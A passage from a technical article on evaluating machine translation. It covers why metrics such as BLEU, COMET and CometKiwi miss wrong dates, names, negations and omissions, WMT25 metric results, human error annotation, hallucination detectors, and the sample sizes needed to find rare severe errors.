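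Training without any target sentences can also help. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, rewarded NLLB translation models with the average of their LaBSE and CometKiwi scores. The chrF++ score rose in all 13 languages. In Swahili, the smaller model gained 1.9 points, versus 2.7 after three passes over human translations of the same sentences. In Arabic it gained only 0.1, which the researchers attribute partly to CometKiwi's weakness in that language. In Tibetan, a longer training run without early stopping made the model collapse. Once all its candidate translations scored almost the same, the method turned tiny differences in score into large updates.

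These methods rely on the same kinds of scorer that miss partial mismatches when used as filters. The scorers have an easier task here, because they compare translations of one sentence and don't need a cut-off that works for every sentence. But *M^2PO* (2025) identifies a "zone of uncertainty" in quality scores for translations that cover only part of the source's meaning. Using the same metric for training and testing can hide such errors. *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2025) reports COMET gains of 0.02 to 0.04 for a Slovene LLM, but it also used COMET to rank the model's training examples.

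A score for the whole sentence also doesn't identify which word is wrong. *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (2025), a survey of LLM translation, describes a method that rewards individual tokens instead and outperforms sentence-level rewards. However, even a perfect scorer needs at least one correct candidate. If a model has learned to write "Bern" on every hotel page, all of its candidates may name the wrong city.

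## Which evaluations catch meaning errors in fluent output?

Some errors remain after filtering and training, so developers also have to check the model's translations for them. BLEU, the most familiar test score, can rank a translation with the wrong date above a correct one. Suppose the human reference is "The meeting takes place on Friday the 28th of May ." One system gives the date as the 12th but otherwise matches the reference word for word. Another correctly writes "On Friday the 28th of May we have a meeting ." Both outputs have 11 tokens, counting the full stop. The table shows how many of each output's word sequences also appear in the reference.

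| Sequence length | Wrong date | Correct but reworded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| 2 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| 4 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| BLEU | 70.2 | 38.2 |

BLEU combines the four shares, $p_1$ to $p_4$, as a geometric mean:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

BLEU counts the word sequences that an output shares with the reference, and penalises outputs shorter than the reference. The length penalty doesn't apply here because the outputs are the same length as the reference. A wrong date breaks only the few sequences that contain it, whereas a different word order breaks sequences throughout the sentence.

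### What learned metrics add

COMET and similar metrics compare embeddings instead of exact words, and they learn from human ratings how much a difference matters. A correct rewording can therefore score well, but so can a sentence with one wrong number, because its embedding is still close to that of the correct sentence. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used COMET to choose among many candidate translations, so that any errors it failed to penalize would appear in the chosen translations. They found that COMET was not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names, and that extra training on artificial errors did not fully solve the problem.

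Challenge sets test directly whether a metric catches translation errors. Each example has a good translation and a wrong one, and the metric passes if it scores the good one higher. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) covered 68 kinds of error in *ACES*, from changed characters to mistakes that only world knowledge would reveal. They advised developers to combine metrics with different strengths and to give more weight to the source and less to overlap with the reference.

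*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) kept the machine translation fixed and planted errors in the reference instead. This matters for web data because a test set taken from a mined corpus will contain misaligned references. The original references were human-checked translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean. In the table, the percentage is how often a metric scored the translation higher with the damaged reference than with the clean one. The second number is the average drop in score, on each metric's own scale.

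| Change to the reference | chrF | xCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0%, 19.7 | 2%, 0.326 | 1%, 8.10 |
| Replaced by a neighbouring sentence | 0%, 26.9 | 4%, 0.463 | 4%, 7.11 |
| Neighbouring sentence added | 0%, 13.0 | 3%, 0.123 | 0%, 7.23 |
| Negation added or removed | 6%, 5.3 | 7%, 0.073 | 4%, 1.16 |
| Replaced by another language | 0%, 40.0 | 12%, 0.176 | 14%, 0.78 |
| Names swapped | 98%, −43.3 | 27%, 0.060 | 23%, 1.18 |

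Scores from all three metrics nearly always changed when a negation was changed, but only slightly. xCOMET's score fell more than four times as much for typing errors, which left the meaning intact, as for errors that reversed it. A metric like this could rank a correct translation above one with a missing "not" and still give the wrong one a high score.

The figures for names are harder to believe. Changing a name in the reference should reduce its overlap with a correct translation, yet chrF rose by 43 points on average, and it rose more when fewer names had changed. Perhaps the altered references were closer in wording to the machine translation than the originals were. If so, the experiment overstates how often metrics miss a wrong name. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that learned metrics are more robust also depends on this one result. Across their other six types of damage, chrF's average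 error rate is about 1%, compared with 5% for xCOMET and 4% for MetricX-24.

*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) tested translations in tasks where people or programs had to use them to reach a goal. Scores from a reference-free COMET model correlated only weakly with success and did not adequately reflect errors in names or negation. However, in *Omnilingual MT*'s human evaluation, metrics usually agreed with people when a translation was an obvious hallucination or had the opposite meaning. The metrics were less reliable at distinguishing the most important words in a sentence, and tended to favour literal translations.

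Automatic metrics are also weak at detecting omissions. *M^2PO* reports results on HalOmi, a benchmark of hallucinations and omissions. When the test included partial omissions, a large CometKiwi model's performance fell by 11.6 points and xCOMET's by 10.8. An LLM-based measure of how much of the source a translation covers lost only 0.5 points on partial hallucinations.

### How the 2025 and 2026 competitions changed the picture

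Until recently, learned metrics clearly led WMT's yearly comparison with human ratings, but they did less well in 2025. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) measured how often each metric agreed with a human about which of two translations of the same text was better, and how well its rankings of whole systems matched human rankings. The table gives averages for 14 language pairs, where 1 is perfect agreement.

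| Metric | Information used | Single translations | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Output, reference | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BLEU | Output, reference | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | Source, output, reference | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Source, output | 0.524 | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi | Source, output | 0.484 | 0.526 |
| Sentinel-cand | Output only | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1 | Source, output | 0.489 | 0.849 |

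Sentinel-cand is a deliberately limited baseline that scores a translation without using the source or a reference, so it can't measure whether the meaning is right. It still did slightly better than CometKiwi, a popular filter for training data. GPT-4.1 was the best of the three at ranking systems but did slightly worse than Sentinel-cand at scoring single translations, where a metric has to detect errors such as a wrong date.

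These texts were unusually hard, and many were paragraphs, while several of the metrics had been trained mainly on shorter passages. Lavie and colleagues call the success of simple metrics surprising and ask for more analysis. That success is not enough to conclude that chrF generally detects meaning errors better than COMET, since chrF has the same basic weakness as BLEU.

Researchers also submitted challenge sets to the competition. One, CoDrift, has 3,326 translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. CometKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores. Another challenge set covers 11 language pairs involving African languages, with more than 12,000 human ratings. Most metrics had a correlation below 0.4 with the ratings, and for Portuguese–Emakhuwa it was about 0.1. chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained metric in the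 competition.

WMT (2026) also changed the references, which now consist of machine translations that people have corrected or that software has selected and checked. A metric that relies on them may therefore inherit errors from the original output. In a new task, systems must identify translations with no errors. The organisers subtitled their findings "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", according to the reference list of *Hy-MT3* (2026). *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, likewise reports that open LLMs with fewer than 30 billion parameters rank whole systems very well. But GPT-4.1's results in 2025 show that a model can evaluate whole systems well and still be poor at evaluating single translations.

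### Human error annotation

A bilingual reader can find meaning errors most directly by comparing each translation with its source. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), the reader marks every faulty passage, names the type of error and rates its severity. WMT usually subtracts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler method, the reader marks errors and rates their severity without naming their types, then gives an overall score from 0 to 100.

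MQM gives a developer a list of errors as well as a score. If the readers label omissions and wrong numbers separately, the developer can look for matching faults in the training corpus. The score is less useful because five misplaced commas count as much as one reversed instruction. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), which evaluates subtitles, merges critical errors with major ones because the distinction had little meaning for that material. For a medicine leaflet, counting critical errors separately would make more sense.

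Programs are still poor at marking errors the way people do. In the 2025 competition, a second human annotator's markings matched the first's with F1 scores from about 12% to over 93%, depending on the language, while the best programs rarely exceeded 35%. The low human scores for some languages also show that one annotator's markings aren't a complete list of the errors.

Lavie and colleagues also tested whether metrics could detect catastrophic translations, defined as those with a human score below 10 out of 100. The table gives F1 scores for a second human annotator, the best automatic metric in each language, and a baseline that uses only the source text.

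| English into | Second human | Best metric | Source-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 76% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% | 18% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% | 8% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% | 26% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% | 14% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% | 13% |

In the first three languages, many failures were in the wrong language, dialect or script, and the second annotator found them much more reliably than any metric. The Arabic result looks better than it is, since even a program that couldn't see the translation reached 76%. In Russian, where such failures were rare, neither human judgments nor metric scores agreed well with the first annotator's judgments. The metrics also had an advantage because the team chose each cut-off to give the best result on the test data.

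### Checks aimed at meaning

Several methods are designed to find meaning errors without paying someone to read every translation. The simplest is to train a metric on false translations. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska and colleagues (2024) added artificial examples of known failures to their human ratings, including translations with missing content and fluent sentences unrelated to the source. They reported better results on both human ratings from WMT and a test set of artificial errors. But the CoDrift results suggest that a metric can learn to reject a completely unrelated sentence and still accept one that goes wrong halfway through.

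Another approach is to translate the output back into the source language and compare the result with the original. This lets someone who doesn't know the target language look for errors. However, a difference may come from the second translation instead of the first, and a match doesn't guarantee that the first translation is right. On the imagined hotel site, for example, the German pages say "Basel" where the English pages say "Bern". A German-to-English model trained on those pairs would turn Basel into Bern, and an English-to-German model trained on the same pairs would turn it back. The back-translation would match the original despite the error, so it is important to use a second system trained on different data.

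*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) makes the comparison more specific by having an LLM write questions about facts in the source, then answer them once from the source and once from the back-translation. For the meeting sentence, the question "When does the meeting take place?" might get the answers "Friday the 28th of May" and "Friday the 12th of May". The differing answers reveal an error that an overall similarity score could miss. On a set of biomedical translations with naturally occurring errors, AskQE agreed with human ratings better than other reference-free metrics did.

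AskQE draws its questions from the source, so it is better suited to finding lost or changed facts than invented ones. If a translation adds a warning, AskQE may have no question that would catch it. AskQE would also miss the Basel error if the back-translation system had learned the same wrong pairing.

Vamvas and Sennrich (2022) look for both missing and added content in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*. Their method uses an ordinary translation model to test whether a translation fits a shortened source better than the full one. Suppose the source gives a day and a date, but the output says only "The meeting takes place on Friday." The program removes the date from the source and compares the two scores:

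$$\text{score}(y \mid x_{\text{without date}}) > \text{score}(y \mid x)$$

Here *y* is the translation, *x* is the source, and the score is the average log-probability of the translation's tokens. If removing the date from the source makes the translation more probable, the translation probably omits the date. To find added content, the program removes parts of the translation and checks whether the source becomes more probable under a model that translates in the opposite direction. The method needs no reference translation or human ratings, and it was about as accurate as a quality estimation model trained for the purpose.

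It is less suited to catching a wrong date, where nothing is missing or added. For names, a program can instead look up the people and places in a knowledge base and check whether the output contains their accepted translations. *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026) describes two known problems with this method. A system can raise its score by producing too many names, and it can pass a check for required terms by adding them to the end of a sentence.

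### Hallucination detectors

A hallucination is easier to detect than a wrong date because most of the sentence is unrelated to the source. Xu and colleagues found that when a translation model hallucinates, it keeps drawing on the same few source words. They trained a tiny classifier to recognise this pattern, using about 1,000 examples in which misspellings or extra words had caused some of the translations to go wrong. They then tested it on 831 translations of ordinary sentences that bilingual annotators had labelled.

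The table gives each detector's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't a hallucination. Guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | German–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Source contribution | 91.4% | 96.5% |
| LASER similarity | 89.5% | 75.3% |
| COMET without a reference | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| XLM-R trained on artificial errors | 45.6% | 93.3% |
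| Translation model's own probability | 37.7% | 49.8% |

Source contribution worked best in both languages, but it requires access to the translation model's internal calculations, which commercial systems rarely provide. XLM-R did very well in Chinese but worse than guessing in English, where the test texts were less like its training data. The probability that the translation model assigned to its output was useless, partly because it was low for correct translations with rare words and high for hallucinations made of common ones.

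These results apply only to severe hallucinations. Xu and colleagues counted incomplete translations and those with a few false phrases as "non-hallucinations", so flagging them did not improve a detector's score. They also selected suspicious translations for the test, where 27% of the Chinese outputs and 45% of the English ones were hallucinations.

A more realistic test used Chinese translations of 10,000 English news sentences. Of the 20 translations each detector ranked most suspicious, only 35% to 45% were hallucinations. Requiring two detectors to agree worked better. Source contribution and LASER together flagged nine translations, eight of them hallucinations, and source contribution and XLM-R flagged 12, ten of them hallucinations. Nobody read the rest of the 10,000, so the number of hallucinations the detectors missed is unknown.

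To find toxic errors, Costa-jussà and colleagues also checked how stable translations were. They translated each description of a person with 30 different nouns, such as "parent" or "child", and measured how much the translation of the description changed. Toxicity was about twice as common as usual when the translation was unstable and the source contributed little to it. Flagging such translations can help decide what to read first, but most of them would still be harmless.

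#### An estimator that misses loops

In distilled and back-translated data, Raunak and colleagues treated a translation as a likely repetition loop if its most frequent four-word sequence occurred at least two more times than the most frequent one in the source. They counted the loop only if the translation was also among the 1% with the lowest LASER similarity to their sources.

As a result, it missed almost all the loops. Of the 315 likely loops in the back-translated data from the four noisy models, only two had a low enough similarity to count, possibly because a loop can repeat words that belong in the translation, which would keep its embedding fairly close to the source.

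The obvious remedy is to count loops without requiring low similarity. The loop test flagged only 17 of about 160,000 original human translations, so it would cause few false alarms. The similarity condition is still useful for repeated sentences, because 1,900 of the human translations also matched more than one source, and short replies such as "thank you" can be correct translations of several sentences.

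### When the filter and the metric make the same mistake

Suppose a developer filters a corpus with CometKiwi, which gives a high score to a pair with the wrong date. The model learns from that pair and makes the same kind of error. If the developer then tests the model with CometKiwi, the bad translation may get a high score for the same reason the bad pair did. The model's score could even rise after filtering, because the remaining data contains a higher proportion of pairs that CometKiwi scores highly.

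Developers risk using the same model to filter training data and to evaluate translations, because the same tools do both. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* proposes a filter that uses a quality estimation model and a cut-off chosen for each translation direction. The model a developer uses for filtering is a poor choice for the final test.

No controlled experiment here measures how much filtering distorts a metric, but Lavie and colleagues measured a similar effect. Some systems in the 2025 competition had used automatic metrics in training. When the team excluded systems that might have done so, COMET-22's agreement with human rankings rose from 0.709 to 0.770, and MetricX-25-QE's from 0.681 to 0.747. Agreement hardly changed for chrF and GPT-4.1. The excluded systems differed in other ways too, so the use of metrics in training may not explain the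 whole rise.

The same problem affects systems that generate several translations and choose the one with the best score. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic rankings may favour these systems. The problem can also arise with names if a translation system and its test use the same knowledge base, because the test would then count errors in the knowledge base as correct.

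Checking with a second metric may not be enough, because metrics can share training data. COMET-22 and CometKiwi were trained on the same human ratings, and MetricX-25 was also trained on earlier WMT ratings. Combining scores doesn't necessarily help either. Kim and colleagues took the lower of two xCOMET-type scores, one with a reference and one without. For references with the fewest swapped names, this reduced the error rate from 38% to 21%, but mainly because it ignored the reference in more than half of the cases. Human readers or a direct comparison of numbers and names would provide more independent evidence.

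### Why an average hides rare errors

Suppose a model translates 1,000 sentences, each with a COMET score of 0.85. If one of them becomes a hallucination with a score of 0.30, the average falls to 0.84945, which still rounds to 0.85. Lavie and colleagues estimated that two systems need to differ by about 0.017 on COMET-22 for an 80% chance that human ratings will show a significant difference. Lowering the average by that much would take 31 such hallucinations.

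Average quality is therefore a poor predictor of the rate of severe errors, as it was of added toxicity in Costa-jussà and colleagues' test. A developer who cares about severe errors has to count them separately, which requires a large sample.

If a severe error occurs in one sentence in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one in *n* randomly chosen sentences is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - 0.999^n$$

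For a 95% chance, $0.999^n$ has to be no more than 0.05:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

| Sentences checked | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,995 | 95% |
| 4,603 | 99% |

A reader who finds no meaning errors in 1,000 translated sentences has shown only that the error rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from one with a rate of 2 in 1,000, a reader would have to check about 23,500 sentences from each.

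A detector can reduce this work. Suppose 100 of 100,000 translations have severe errors, and a detector flags 1,000 translations, including 80 of those 100. Then 8% of the flagged translations have severe errors, so checking 36 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. This can show that a problem exists, but estimating how many errors the detector misses also requires checking a random sample of the unflagged translations.

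The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every error and that the sample resembles the text people will translate. If an error occurs only in translations of hotel pages, checking even 3,000 news sentences won't reveal it.

### An order of checks for a low-resource language

Metrics are least reliable in low-resource languages, where bilingual readers may also be hard to find. It makes sense to run automatic checks first and ask the readers to review only the cases those checks can't resolve.

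1. Collect a few hundred test sentences of the kind that people will translate, and have a translator produce or check the references. Don't take the references unchecked from a mined corpus.
2. Run simple programs on every output. They can look for the wrong language or script, missing numbers, repetition loops, identical translations of different sentences, and toxic words with no counterpart in the source. Check a sample of the language labels by hand, since language identifiers can also be unreliable for small languages.
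3. Test the metrics before using them. Ask a speaker to change a number, a name or a negation in 100 correct translations, or delete a clause, and see how often each metric prefers the original. A metric that does so only about half the time is guessing.
4. Compare models using chrF and any learned metric that passed the previous test, leaving out metrics that helped to filter the training data or choose the outputs.
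5. Give readers the most suspicious translations and a random sample, always with the source. Ask them first whether the names, numbers, negations and conditions are right, and only then about style. If nobody can read the target language, use questions and back-translation with a system trained on different data.
6. Repeat the checks for each important type of text, including text that resembles the largest websites in the training corpus. For medical instructions and contracts, have a qualified translator check every translation before anyone relies on it, because a sample can't show that a particular dose or clause is correct.
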